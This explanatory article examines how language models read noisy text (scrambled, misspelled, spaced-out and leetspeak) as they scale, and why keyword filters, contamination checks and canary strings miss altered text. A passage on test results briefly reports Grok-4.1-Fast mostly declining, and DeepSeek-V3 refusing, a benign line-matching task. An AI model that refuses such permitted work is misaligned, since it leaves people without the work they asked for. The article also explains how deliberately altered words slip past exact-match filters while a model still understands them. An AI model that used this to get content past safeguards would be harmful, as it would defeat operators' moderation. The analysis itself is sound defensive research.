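# How Well Language Models Read Noisy Text as They Grow, and What That Means for Keyword Filters, Canary Strings and Contamination Checks

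## Noisy text and the defences that match strings

Noisy text is writing that differs from an original in spelling, letter order, spacing or completeness but keeps some trace of it. It comes from typing errors, scanners that misread a page, and people who disguise words on purpose. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can often restore the original or use its meaning correctly, both of which count as recovery. Many safeguards around these models are lexical defences, which simply compare strings of characters and act only where two strings match.

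Take a harmless sentence about a library in five forms, and suppose that a filter searches each one for the phrase "garden books".

| Form | Text | Search for "garden books" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The librarian moved the garden books to the second shelf. | succeeds |
| Scrambled | The lirbairan mvoed the gadren bokos to the sceond sehlf. | fails |
| Misspelled | The libarian moovd the gardin books to the secund shelf. | fails |
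| Truncated | The librarian moved the garden books to the sec | succeeds |
| Leetspeak | Th3 l1br4r14n m0v3d th3 g4rd3n b00k5 t0 th3 53c0nd 5h3lf. | fails |

The truncated form still triggers the search because the cut comes after the phrase. A search for "second shelf" would fail on all four altered forms.

People can read all five, but at different speeds. In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006), thirty students read eighty sentences in which about 40% of the words had transposed letters. They read normal sentences at 255 words a minute, and slowed to 227 when the swaps were inside words, 189 when they were at the ends and 163 when they were at the beginnings. Replacing letters slows reading far more than moving them. The paper cites an older experiment in which reading time doubled even when the wrong letter looked like the right one, and quadrupled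 when a dissimilar letter began the word. The popular claim that only the first and last letters matter is wrong, since swaps inside words also slow reading. The linguist Stollznow points out in *Sramcbled wrods* that the viral paragraph behind the claim leaves most short words intact and mainly swaps neighbouring letters, whereas a scrambled line of Shakespeare is hard to make out. The library sentence above is easy to read for the same reasons as the viral paragraph.

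Leetspeak, which swaps letters for digits or symbols of similar shape, is a special case of replacement, and people read it surprisingly well. In *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras flashed a string for 50 milliseconds, then timed how quickly students could tell whether a second string was a word. Flashing a leetspeak version of the word helped students recognise it almost as quickly as flashing the word itself; the difference of 4 or 5 milliseconds was not statistically significant. None of the students knew leetspeak. The experiment covers only the first moments of recognising single words, not reading a full page of leetspeak, but the result is consistent with Perea and colleagues' account that much of leetspeak's development came from people evading filters.

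A capable language model would probably restore the scrambled, misspelled and leetspeak forms word for word. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, cite tests from as early as 2023 in which GPT-4 coped with heavily garbled words. A model can only guess at the truncated form. "Second" is a fair guess for "sec", but "shelf" is one of several plausible endings, and a person could do no better.

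### How a model receives text

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens before a model receives it, so the model does not receive letters as a reader does. Tokens are often words or parts of words, and they come from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding, the list of values it computes with. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer may store whole and another may store as "dog" and "s". In the second case, the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but must combine the two pieces.

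Frequency mostly determines what gets into the vocabulary. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, the tokenizer's builder starts from small symbols and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words therefore become single tokens, while rare strings stay in pieces. A frequent typo such as "teh" can get its own token if the builder used unedited web text. Ordinary words can also be split. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) shows one tokenizer cutting "bury" into "b" and "ury", and reports that models generally do better on inputs where no word is split.

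This is why one changed letter can matter so much. "Garden" is likely to be a single token, while "G4rd3n" might be split into "g", "4", "rd", "3" and "n", none of which has much to do with gardens. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured the effect across five families of tokenizer. With a tenth of the text corrupted, each changed character altered between 2.7 and 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered only 1.0 to 1.7. The researchers also trained three models that read word pieces and one that reads single characters, which avoids this splitting. When a tenth of the characters were replaced in a sentence-similarity test, the character model kept 70% of its performance on clean text and the others kept 49% to 55%.

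A large model can still read text split into single characters almost as well as normally tokenized text. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models school arithmetic problems with the spelling unchanged but every character as its own token. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 93.0% of the problems, against 95.6% with normal tokens. The smallest model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. The models did not comment on the odd input or write out a repaired version first, so they recombine the characters internally.

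Those two models differ in scale. Scale means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and usually also the amount of training data and computation, because developers tend to increase all three together. A larger model has therefore often read more text, including more misspellings, so comparing models of different sizes seldom isolates the effect of size.

### Noise and encoding

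An encoding hides information without destroying it. It never turns two different originals into the same result, so a second rule can undo it exactly. Noise can destroy information because it may make two different originals identical, and a reader then can't tell from the altered string alone which one the writer meant.

Leetspeak with a fixed table (4 for A, 3 for E, 1 for I, 5 for S) is an encoding as long as the original contains no digits. If it does, reversing the substitution turns "page 451" into "page asi". Looser styles, in which the writer picks among several symbols for each letter, need a larger table and make the original text less certain. Filter operators can handle an encoding easily through normalisation, which means rewriting the text into a standard form before searching it. A careful operator would search both the raw and the rewritten text, because normalisation can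 garble genuine numbers.

Scrambling the inner letters of words is strictly a form of noise, because it can make different words indistinguishable. "Form" and "from" have the same first letter, last letter and contents, so a reader who ignores the order of the inner letters cannot tell them apart. In the British National Corpus, a large sample of English, Sperduti and Moreo found that 1,372 of nearly 1.1 million distinct strings, about 0.12%, can be confused with another string in this way. The problem is larger in running text, because words like "form" and "from" are common. At the average frequency Sperduti and Moreo give, those strings account for some 2.5 million occurrences in a corpus of roughly 100 million words.

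Context is usually enough to choose between the remaining candidates. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out each such word and checked whether BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored the correct candidate above the others. It did in 96.6% of about 2.55 million sentences. The surrounding words were clean, which made the task easier than reading a fully scrambled page. Even so, a scrambled English sentence usually holds enough information to determine the original, although no rule that looks at each word separately could recover it.

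Truncation is the most extreme case because it removes words entirely. Nothing in "to the sec" determines "shelf", so a model that supplies the word is predicting it or remembering it from training. Misspellings fall in between. "Secund" is obviously "second", but a slip that turns "shelf" into "shell" leaves a real word that happens to be wrong.

Researchers usually generate the noise they test models on. Tao and colleagues used four kinds: randomly replaced characters, dropped words, neighbouring-key typos, and errors typical of scanned text, such as "m" for "rn". *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) also uses inserted and repeated characters, stray punctuation and leetspeak. When it deletes whole words, it mainly removes fillers such as "actually", to preserve the important part of the prompt. Noise percentages are not comparable across different kinds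 of noise. In Tao and colleagues' tests of nine models that turn sentences into vectors, dropping 10% of the words left 87% to 89% of performance on clean text, while replacing 10% of the characters left 51% to 63%.

### Four lexical defences

Keyword filters check the user's prompt before a deployed model processes it and the model's answer before the user gets it. *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes word filters that block exact matches in both places. According to the launch announcement, customers could list up to 10,000 phrases of at most three words each. Microsoft offers similar lists for inputs and outputs, and lets an operator enter a regular expression, a pattern that can cover several spellings, instead of a fixed term. Such lists are seldom the only barrier. Microsoft presents its lists as an addition to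 AI classifiers, which judge content by learned features and which it calls sufficient for most moderation.

Developers also apply blocklists to training data, before the model exists. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, describe dropping every document that contains a listed word as one of the most common ways to remove toxic or explicit material, and note that it is often unclear whether one match should be enough. Other lists reject pages by their web address. A finished model's search tool can also refuse addresses or pages on a blocklist, for instance to keep the model from looking up the answers to a test. Blocklists can also remove text that should be kept. Albalak and colleagues cite an audit of C4, a widely used collection of web text, which found that its word list disproportionately removed writing by and about minorities.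 A developer who lengthens a list to catch more spellings risks removing more of this writing. Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, warn more generally that rule-based filters "can be brittle".

Contamination checks look for test questions in training data, because a model trained on the questions may score well by remembering them. The usual method is n-gram overlap, which searches for runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters that occur in both texts. Albalak and colleagues report that the builders of GPT-3's training set and of the Pile, an open collection, looked for shared runs of 13. Another team removed a training document if its set of 13-grams was more than 80% similar to a test document's, and the tool Data Portraits matches runs of 50 characters. The library sentence has ten words, which make six runs of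 five, and a change to "garden" breaks five of them. The sentence is too short to contain a run of 13 words, so a check of that length could match it only together with neighbouring sentences. Developers can run these checks before training to delete matches, or afterwards to judge how far to trust a score.

A canary string is a long random sequence that test creators place in their files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. If developers do not, an auditor can later check whether the model has learned the sequence, which would be evidence that it trained on the file. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, includes a canary in each task. Unlike the other three defences, a canary search matches a label attached to the text, so it misses questions that someone has copied without the label, even if their wording is unchanged. If a character of the label changes,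 no one can use context to restore it, because a random string has no meaning.

### Two measurements

The gap between a string-matching defence and a model is the share of altered texts that the defence misses and the model recovers. If the string match stays fixed and larger models recover everything that smaller ones do and more, the gap can only stay the same or widen as models grow. It can never exceed the defence's miss rate, so a defence that catches every altered text leaves no gap at any scale.

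Zhuo and colleagues' arithmetic results strongly support the condition about scale. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) supports it more mildly. With typos at a rate of 10%, small models in Google's Gemma family lost 9.9% of their performance and large ones lost 3.7%. Altıntaş and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from scale. They trained the same design at 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the average loss across many kinds of altered text was 26%, 26% and 22%. These last two studies report losses relative to each model's own score on clean text. For a filter, however, the absolute score matters, because a larger model that loses the same fraction of a higher score still understands more of the text that gets past the filter.

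To measure the gap, meaning the share of texts that the model can read and the filter misses, researchers need to test both on the same texts, which they rarely do. Separate tests leave a wide range of possible answers. Suppose a model recovers 60% of a set of altered texts and a filter misses 40% of a similar set. The gap could be anywhere from zero, if the filter misses only texts that the model cannot read, to 40%, if the model can read every text the filter misses. Multiplying the two figures gives 24%, which is right only if escaping the filter and being readable are unrelated. They are often related, because heavier alteration tends to make a text both more likely to escape the filter and harder for the model to recover. In that case, 24% is too high.

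## Theory: what can be recovered, and when an exact match fails

A reader can restore damaged text because much of any text is predictable. Someone who has read "The librarian moved the garden b" hardly needs the next four letters to recognize "bench". Information theory measures this predictability with entropy, the average number of binary digits (bits) per letter that the most efficient encoding of a language would use. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely at every point, English would have an entropy of 4.76 bits per letter. Its actual entropy is far lower, and the difference, as a fraction of that maximum, is called redundancy.

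Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), estimated that share with a guessing game. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and learned the right answer after each mistake. In one passage the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. When the subject knew about 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right 80% of the time, compared with 18% for the best guess with no preceding letters, which is a space. From these results Shannon estimated that English has an entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter and a redundancy of roughly 75%. His 1948 estimate of redundancy, which counted only patterns within eight letters, was about 50%.

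Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, which fits the earlier observation that completing "sec" is easier than guessing the next word. Guessing backwards was nearly as accurate as guessing forwards, with 66 correct first guesses out of 101 compared with 70. A text missing its beginning should therefore be about as easy to repair as one missing its end.

Developers train language models to play much the same guessing game, with tokens instead of letters. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to measure the predictability of 925 stories from the forum Reddit. Their result works out at roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, in line with Shannon's range. Children's stories were more predictable than the Reddit stories and poetry was less predictable, which suggests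 that the same noise would make a poem harder to recover. Models can also use far more context than Shannon tested. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that predictions of web text were still improving after about 10,000 characters.

### The noisy-channel rule

The classic approach to spelling correction treats a noisy text as an original that has passed through a channel, which changed some of its letters. The reader sees only what came out and has to work out what most probably went in. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

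P(original | noisy) ∝ P(noisy | original) × P(original)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(original) is the prior, the probability that someone would write the original text. P(noisy | original) is the probability that the channel would turn that original into the text on the page. The rule describes the best any reader could do, though a chatbot does not carry out the multiplication explicitly.

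In *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example of the typo "acress" and six English words that are one typing error away from it. The word frequencies come from about 404 million words of text, and the error probabilities come from counts of typing errors. For each word, the last column below gives the product of its frequency and error probability as a share of the total for all six.

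| Candidate | Slip | Probability of slip, per million | Frequency of word, per million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| across | e for o | 9.3 | 299 | 37% |
| actress | t left out | 117 | 23.1 | 35% |
| acres | extra s, in either of two places | 66.3 | 31.8 | 28% |
| access | r for c | 0.2 | 91.6 | 0.3% |
| caress | first two letters swapped | 1.6 | 1.7 | under 0.1% |
| cress | extra a | 1.4 | 0.5 | under 0.1% |

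"Across" is about 13 times as common as "actress", but a typist is about 13 times as likely to type "acress" when they mean "actress" as when they mean "across". The two effects nearly cancel, and without context the rule narrowly picks "across".

The typo appeared between "versatile" and "whose". Jurafsky and Martin estimate that "actress" and "across" are equally likely to follow "versatile", but that "whose" is about 170 times as likely to follow "actress" as to follow "across". Multiplied by the 13-fold difference in how likely the two slips are, this favors "actress" by about 2,100 to 1.

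*Probability scoring for spelling correction* (Church and Gale, 1991) evaluated an early program built on this rule. The human judges were extremely reluctant to choose a correction from the typo alone, but were much more comfortable once they could see a line or two of the surrounding text. Context also improved the program, but only with careful estimates of the context's probabilities, and some of the estimation methods that Church and Gale tried were useless.

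A model that predicts text better has a sharper prior over what the original text said. Suppose noise has erased ten characters. A reader who knew nothing about English would face 27^10 possible fillings, about 200 trillion. A model that needs 2 bits per character narrows these to roughly 2^20 plausible fillings, about a million, and one that needs 1 bit per character narrows them to roughly a thousand. The better model can therefore identify the original from fewer surviving letters.

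This is the main theoretical reason to expect recovery to improve with scale, but it applies only to the extent that larger models are better predictors. Scheibner and colleagues compared four models and found that three agreed almost perfectly at long contexts, although one had 8 billion parameters and the other two about 1 billion. The fourth did somewhat worse despite having 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers had trained it themselves on at most a hundredth as much data as the others.

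The rule needs an estimate of how likely each error is, as well as a good prior. In *A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) paired language models with a small table of how often writers confuse characters that sound or look alike. On one group of tests, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 59.1 out of 100 this way, against 31.8 when it was prompted for corrections with ten examples.

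The combination had trouble with rare names. One test sentence mentioned a trip to Suzhou in Anhui province. The language model gave that city a probability of 3 in a million, and gave 0.39% to the famous Suzhou in Jiangsu, whose name differs by one similar-sounding character. This 1,300-to-1 ratio outweighed the evidence from the written characters, so the system replaced the correct name with the more famous one. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the written characters more weight whenever the model was unsure what came next. A strong prior risks this kind of error wherever the true text is improbable, which includes most names and numbers.

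In the "acress" example the neighbouring words were clean. When they are noisy too, the prior becomes less reliable. Hahn, Keller and colleagues (2019) observed this effect in people in *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty*, which tracked the eyes of sixteen readers of news articles with errors in either 10% or 50% of the words. At the higher rate, the readers slowed down even on correctly spelled words. Hahn and colleagues attribute this to damaged context, which makes the next word harder to predict, and a small character-based language model showed the same pattern. The readers still answered 72% of comprehension questions correctly, against 70% in an earlier experiment with clean copies. Damaged context probably makes a model's recovery fall faster than the noise rate alone would suggest.

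### What no reader can restore

Noise can leave more than one plausible original. If a smudge hides the middle of a word in "The library closes at noon on T…sday", the writer may have meant Tuesday or Thursday. If the two are equally likely, any reader, including a model of any size, will be wrong half the time. The best possible reader chooses the most probable original and is wrong whenever the writer meant another. A larger model can approach that reader's accuracy but can't exceed it without further information, such as a later sentence or knowledge of the library's opening hours. This limit is stricter for exact wording than for meaning, since anyone can still tell that the library closes early one day a week.

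Scrambled English words are rarely ambiguous. The few confusable strings that Sperduti and Moreo found nearly all fit just two words, and context usually shows which one the writer meant. When the correct word was "form" rather than "from", BERT chose it 99.7% of the time, but it did much worse on a few pairs. It chose "spectre" over "sceptre" in only 39% of the sentences where "spectre" was correct, and "enquire" over "Enrique" in 48% of those where "enquire" was correct, both below chance. One of the failures was "I enquire, as I sit down on the floor beside him", where most people would choose the verb. BERT's errors therefore come partly from real ambiguity and partly from the weakness of a small, old model, and better models can reduce only the second kind.

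Sperduti and Moreo also tried ignoring the order of all the letters, including the first and last. This made ten times as many strings confusable, 13,904 in all, but BERT still picked the right word 97.0% of the time. Many of the additional cases were short words such as "how" and "who". Even losing the letter order completely leaves little ambiguity, as long as the surrounding words are clean.

A training experiment gives weaker evidence on the same point. Sperduti and Moreo trained three miniature versions of BERT on Wikipedia: one on normal text, one with the inner letters of longer words in alphabetical order, and one with all the letters of each word in alphabetical order. On a standard set of language tasks, the models averaged 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694, respectively. Four times as much training raised the second model to 0.709 and left the third at 0.694. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that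 sorting the inner letters mostly hides information, while sorting all the letters destroys some. But the differences are small, and the model trained on normal text did not get the extra training. Alphabetical order also gives each word one fixed new spelling that a model can learn like any other, so the result is little evidence of how well models read random scrambles.

### How often an exact match survives

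An exact match needs every unit of a string, whether a word or a character, to be intact, so redundancy does not help it. If noise alters each unit independently with probability p, a string of n units survives intact with probability (1 − p)^n.

| String | Noise | Probability that the string survives |
|---|---|---|
| 13 words | 5% of words | 0.51 |
| 13 words | 10% of words | 0.25 |
| 50 characters | 2% of characters | 0.36 |
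| 36-character identifier | 1% of characters | 0.70 |
| 36-character identifier | 5% of characters | 0.16 |

For small p, a string's chance of surviving unaltered depends mainly on n × p, the expected number of alterations. A string with one expected alteration, like the 50 characters in the table, survives a little over a third of the time. The effect of a noise rate also depends on whether it refers to words or characters. At Shannon's average of 4.5 letters per word, a 13-word string has about 70 characters, including spaces, so altering 1% of characters breaks about half of all 13-word strings.

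Carefully edited text is much cleaner than this. The newswire that Church and Gale used had about 500 typos per million words, so more than 99% of its 13-word strings would contain no typos. Jurafsky and Martin cite error rates of 1–2% when people carefully retype printed text and 10–15% in web queries. If these are shares of words, a 13-word string has an 88% chance of containing no errors at a 1% rate and a 12% chance at 15%.

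A long document is easier to catch, because a single intact passage can be enough. The next table gives the probability that at least one run of 13 words in a text survives, again assuming that errors are independent.

| Words altered | 13-word text | 26-word text | 200-word text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 25% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 92% |
| 30% | 1% | 5% | 44% |

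A short test question can thus go undetected at a noise level that would almost never hide a full page. Long documents lose this advantage if the rule requires a large overlap. The expected share of intact 13-word runs is also (1 − p)^13, which drops below 80% once noise alters about 1.7% of the words. A rule with an 80% threshold, like one in the survey by Albalak and colleagues, would start to miss copies around there.

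Real errors cluster instead of occurring independently. In the human corrections that Hahn and colleagues used, 36% of misspellings were phonetic (spelled as the word sounds), and only 11% were swapped or repeated letters. Phonetic errors fall on words that are hard to spell, and the same writer is likely to repeat them. Scanners can also garble one page and leave the next clean. Clustering helps exact matching. If half of a text collection is clean and the other half has 10% of its words altered, the average error rate is 5%, but 63% of 13-word strings survive, compared with 51% if the same errors were spread evenly across the collection.

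Evenly spaced errors have the opposite effect. If a hyphen splits one word at the end of every ten-word line in a scanned column, only 10% of the words are damaged, yet no run of 13 intact words survives, however long the document is. Normalisation easily solves this particular problem by rejoining the split words.

The formula is least useful for deliberate alteration. Someone trying to get a word past a keyword filter is certain to alter that word and has no reason to alter the others. An exact filter then misses the word unless its list includes the altered spelling. The unaltered words around it give a model the best conditions for recovering it, much as when BERT had to fill a single blank in a sentence.

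### Prose and random strings

A canary string has no redundancy. An experiment in radio engineering shows how much redundancy matters. Transmitters add check bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors, and a conventional receiver treats all possible messages as equally likely. Yue, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Error Control Coding with Foundation Models for Future Communications*, sent English text in blocks of eight characters and gave the receiver a language model to estimate which messages were more likely. At one signal strength, the receiver's failure rate was less than a tenth of a standard estimate of the lowest rate possible with random data, because English is not random. When the data has no structure, the language model doesn't help and the method reduces to conventional decoding.

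A common 36-character identifier has four hyphens and 32 digits, each with sixteen possible values. If the digits are fully random, each carries 4 bits, the maximum for sixteen values. When a smudge hides one digit, the best guess is right one time in sixteen. When one digit has been replaced by another and the reader does not know which digit changed, there are 480 equally likely originals. Predicting English better does not help in either case. A model that had memorised the string in training could restore it, but from memory rather than context.

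The same noise can therefore destroy a canary and leave the text beside it readable. If noise alters 5% of characters, the identifier survives intact only 16% of the time. About one in five words in the surrounding prose also changes, but a capable model could probably restore many of them from context.

A defender who keeps a list of canaries has an easier task than the model, because the defender only has to check whether a damaged string is close to one on the list. Random identifiers differ so much that a near match is practically never an accident. The chance that a random identifier differs from a given canary in three digits or fewer is about 5 in 10^32. With 5% of characters replaced, an exact search would find 16% of canaries, while a search that tolerates up to three wrong characters would find 90%. Tolerance is riskier in a keyword filter because ordinary words are often similar,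 such as "shelf" and "shell", which differ by one letter.

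## Tests of models on different kinds of noise

Scrambled English usually holds enough information to determine the original, so in principle a model could read nearly all of it. How well models seem to do depends partly on the task. In some tests, the model has to restore the original text. In others, it has to answer a question using the text, or match two texts exactly, for example by listing the lines that one copy has and another lacks. A model has to get all ten words of the library sentence right to restore it, but needs only "second" to say which shelf the books went to. Researchers tend to report results on all these tasks as robustness, which makes the numbers look more comparable than they are.

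### Scrambled letters

In 2023 several language models could read mildly scrambled text, and one could read even heavily scrambled text. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of tests called Scrambled Bench. It scrambled 418 sentences from RealtimeQA, a weekly news quiz, under three rules. The mildest kept the first and last letter of each word in place, a harsher one kept only the first letter, and the harshest shuffled all the letters in each word. Digits were left unchanged. Under the harshest rule, "Jon Rahm" became "oJn amRh".

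The score for restoring a text was the recovery rate, the share of the damage that a model undid:

recovery rate = (D_scrambled − D_restored) / D_scrambled

D is the edit distance from the original sentences, added up over the whole test. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to get back to the original. If a scrambled sentence is 60 edits away from the original and the model's version is three edits away, the rate is 95%. The rate is negative when a model's text is further from the original than the scrambled input was, which happened with some models.

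GPT-4 scored above 95% under all three rules when every word was scrambled. GPT-3.5-turbo, text-davinci-003, Falcon-180b and Llama-2-70b scored fairly close to GPT-4 when the first and last letters stayed in place, but their scores fell sharply as the rules got harsher. GPT-4 fell below 95% only when Cao and colleagues scrambled just a fifth of the words. This is probably because of how the score is calculated, since a mistaken change to an intact word lowers the score more when there are fewer scrambled words to fix.

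The same researchers also asked 346 questions about the news with the relevant sentence scrambled. A model can sometimes guess the answer without reading anything, so they ran a baseline in which random letters replaced the real ones. They measured how much each model's score rose from that baseline when the text was clean, and reported the share of that gain it kept when the text was scrambled. With every word fully scrambled, GPT-4 kept 87.8%. For instance, if it had scored 50% on the random letters and 98% on clean text, it would have scored about 92% on scrambled text. The 87.8% for answering and the 95% for restoring have different denominators, so they do not show that GPT-4 was worse at answering.

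The models differed most clearly on word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt also contained clean worked examples.

| Words scrambled in the question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 52.8 | 46.9 |
| 20% | 66.5 | 49.6 | 40.9 |
| 50% | 67.7 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| 100% | 64.2 | 29.9 | 26.8 |

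The test has roughly 250 problems, so GPT-4's small changes in score could easily be due to chance. The other two models each lost about 43% of their score. The digits were intact, which helped all three models because a garbled number can rarely be recovered from context.

The news sentences date from March to August 2023, so the models almost certainly had not seen them in training and could not have recognized them from a few fragments and repeated them from memory. General knowledge may still have helped. Jon Rahm was famous before 2023, and a model that has read about him has a strong prior for his name. An obscure golfer's name would be harder to recover, as the lesser-known Suzhou was for the Chinese spelling corrector. The arithmetic problems come from a collection published in 2017, so memory may have helped with those.

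An average recovery rate also doesn't show how many sentences were restored perfectly. This matters to a defender who restores a text and then runs an exact search on it, because three leftover errors in a 20-word sentence can break every run of 13 words.

### Spaces inside words

In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words, as a bad PDF conversion does. This keeps the letters in order but changes the spacing, the reverse of scrambling. They used eleven rates, from no added spaces to a space between every two letters. At a moderate rate "librarian" might become "lib ra rian", and at the top rate it becomes "l i b r a r i a n".

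Even at the lowest of these rates, with a space inserted in one possible place in ten, a run of 13 words of average length survives intact less than 1% of the time, so a naive exact match will almost always miss it. A defender can easily fix this by deleting all the spaces from both texts before comparing them, though in a keyword filter this creates some false matches ("this land" then contains "island").

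In one task, the models received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and had to list the missing lines. In the other, the copy had extra lines, and the models had to list those. The documents were 100 commercial contracts, 100 sets of changes to computer code, and 100 texts that each contained 80 school arithmetic problems with their solutions. A line counted only if the model reproduced it exactly, ignoring capitalization. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses lines or reports wrong ones.

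Tong and colleagues tested six models, two of them (Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.2) both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of eight variants. On the missing-lines test with the contracts and arithmetic texts, the scores of Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku followed a U-shaped curve. They fell as the spaces increased, were lowest at moderate rates, and partly recovered when spaces separated every letter. GPT-5.2 had the flattest curve and Claude 4.5 Haiku the deepest. On code, the scores first rose a little, perhaps because a few spaces break up long names such as "getUserByEmailAndPassword".

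The other models did not show the pattern. Grok-4.1-Fast mostly just declined, and Qwen3-Plus was erratic. DeepSeek-V3 did poorly throughout and returned almost nothing but errors and refusals on fully spaced contracts. Tong and colleagues suspect that a content filter was reacting to the unusual characters, which it could do without decoding the text.

Models found extra lines much more easily than missing ones. All three U-curve models stayed near the maximum on code. The clearest dip was on arithmetic texts, where Claude 4.5 Haiku fell from about 0.95 to 0.75 and then rose back.

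The recovery at the top rate is strange because the fully spaced text contains the least information. Wherever two letters are still joined, a reader knows that no word ends between them, and the top rate removes all of those clues. An ideal reader could therefore never do better on the fully spaced version than on a half-spaced one, so the models' difficulty in the middle of the range must come from how they process the text.

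Tong and colleagues propose that models read nearly normal text by whole words, which arrive as familiar tokens, and fully spaced text letter by letter. Text in between mixes whole words, pieces of words and single letters, and neither way of reading works well on it. Qwen3-32B's score of 93.0% on arithmetic when every character was its own token fits this idea, since that input was also perfectly regular.

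They ran several tests of the idea, of uneven strength:

- Adding three worked examples to the prompt did not remove the valley. This suggests that the models understood the task and had trouble with the text itself, but the researchers tried it only with Gemini 3.0 Flash on contracts.
- Extra spaces and tabs between words did little harm. That is good evidence that the damage comes from breaking up words, since the prompt was just as untidy.
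- Putting the spaces only after the first character of a word made the U much shallower, and on code it steadily improved the scores. Tong and colleagues conclude that irregularity matters, not the amount of fragmentation. But this rule adds at most one space per word, so even at its top setting it fills only about a quarter of the possible places. A fair comparison would use the same number of spaces in both conditions.
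- The variety of tokens in the text also rose and then fell as spaces increased, but it peaked at a lower rate than the one where the models did worst. The researchers measured this with a tokenizer made for GPT-4, whereas Gemini and Claude cut up text differently.

Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's scores on the contracts but did not remove the valley, and it mostly failed to help Gemini 3.0 Flash. All of this evidence comes from the models' outputs. Experiments on a model's internals can test the two-mode idea more directly.

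The researchers also gave the models 500 separate arithmetic word problems, with extended reasoning switched off. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored close to the maximum at every noise rate, while Gemini 3.0 Flash's scores again followed a clear U-shaped curve. The results probably differ from those on the line-matching tasks because the input is one problem instead of 80 and the output is a single number. A model can still add up apples if it understands "ap ples" only approximately, whereas misreading one fragment in a contract may lead it to report the wrong line.

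The arithmetic result is more relevant to the gap between models and filters, because text that escapes a filter matters if the model understands it. The line-matching result matters more for using a model to do the filter's job, such as checking whether two damaged documents share the same passages. A model that is excellent at the arithmetic task can still be mediocre at line matching.

### Typos, look-alike characters and leetspeak

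Ordinary typos do less damage than the noise in the experiments above. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tested models on typos based on the keyboard layouts of several languages, and human judges checked that the typos looked realistic. Even the larger models lost some performance, and adding more worked examples to the prompt did not make models more robust. This matches what Tong and colleagues saw with added spaces.

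Noise seems to hurt reasoning tasks most. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) cites work by Gan and colleagues in which a few typos substantially reduced models' reasoning scores. Cao and colleagues found that scrambling dialogues tended to hurt performance more on questions involving arithmetic than on other kinds, even for GPT-4. When a problem takes several steps, one misread word has more chances to make the answer wrong.

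Most of these tests are in English, and the results may not carry over to languages that people type differently. Writers of Japanese and Chinese usually type the sound of a word and let software convert it into characters, so a typing error can produce a correctly written but wrong word, like "shell" for "shelf". READIN, a Chinese test that the Japanese study describes, includes both these typing errors and speech recognition errors.

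Scanning replaces, drops and merges characters as well as adding spaces, but Tong and colleagues tested only added spaces. They summarize earlier work on scanning errors and typos as showing that models tolerate mild noise and get worse as it becomes heavier. Their warning that moderate damage may be worse than extreme damage is plausible for scans in which most of the errors are words split by added spaces, but it is a guess for scans full of wrong letters.

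*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) tested whether chatbots recognized look-alike characters, which come from a different alphabet or symbol set but resemble ordinary ones on screen. Popular models recognized many of them but missed some that people read easily, including one version of the digit 7. The researchers were searching for characters that models would miss, so the results don't show how often models fail on average. They also asked about each character directly. Neighbouring letters would usually help a model identify a character inside an ordinary word, but neighbouring digits would not help inside a number.

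Leetspeak has surprisingly little solid measurement behind it, considering how old it is:

- *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* includes it among 15 alterations to trivia questions, but the comparison across model sizes averages all 15. The others include emoji, slang and repeated words, most of which are easier to ignore. At the lowest intensity only one character changes.
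- Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, test fact-checking systems on altered claims. A score there mixes reading the claim with knowing whether it is true.
- Leivada, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *A Sentence is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, use text with digits in place of letters to ask whether models understand language at all, which is a much broader question than how much of a text they recover.

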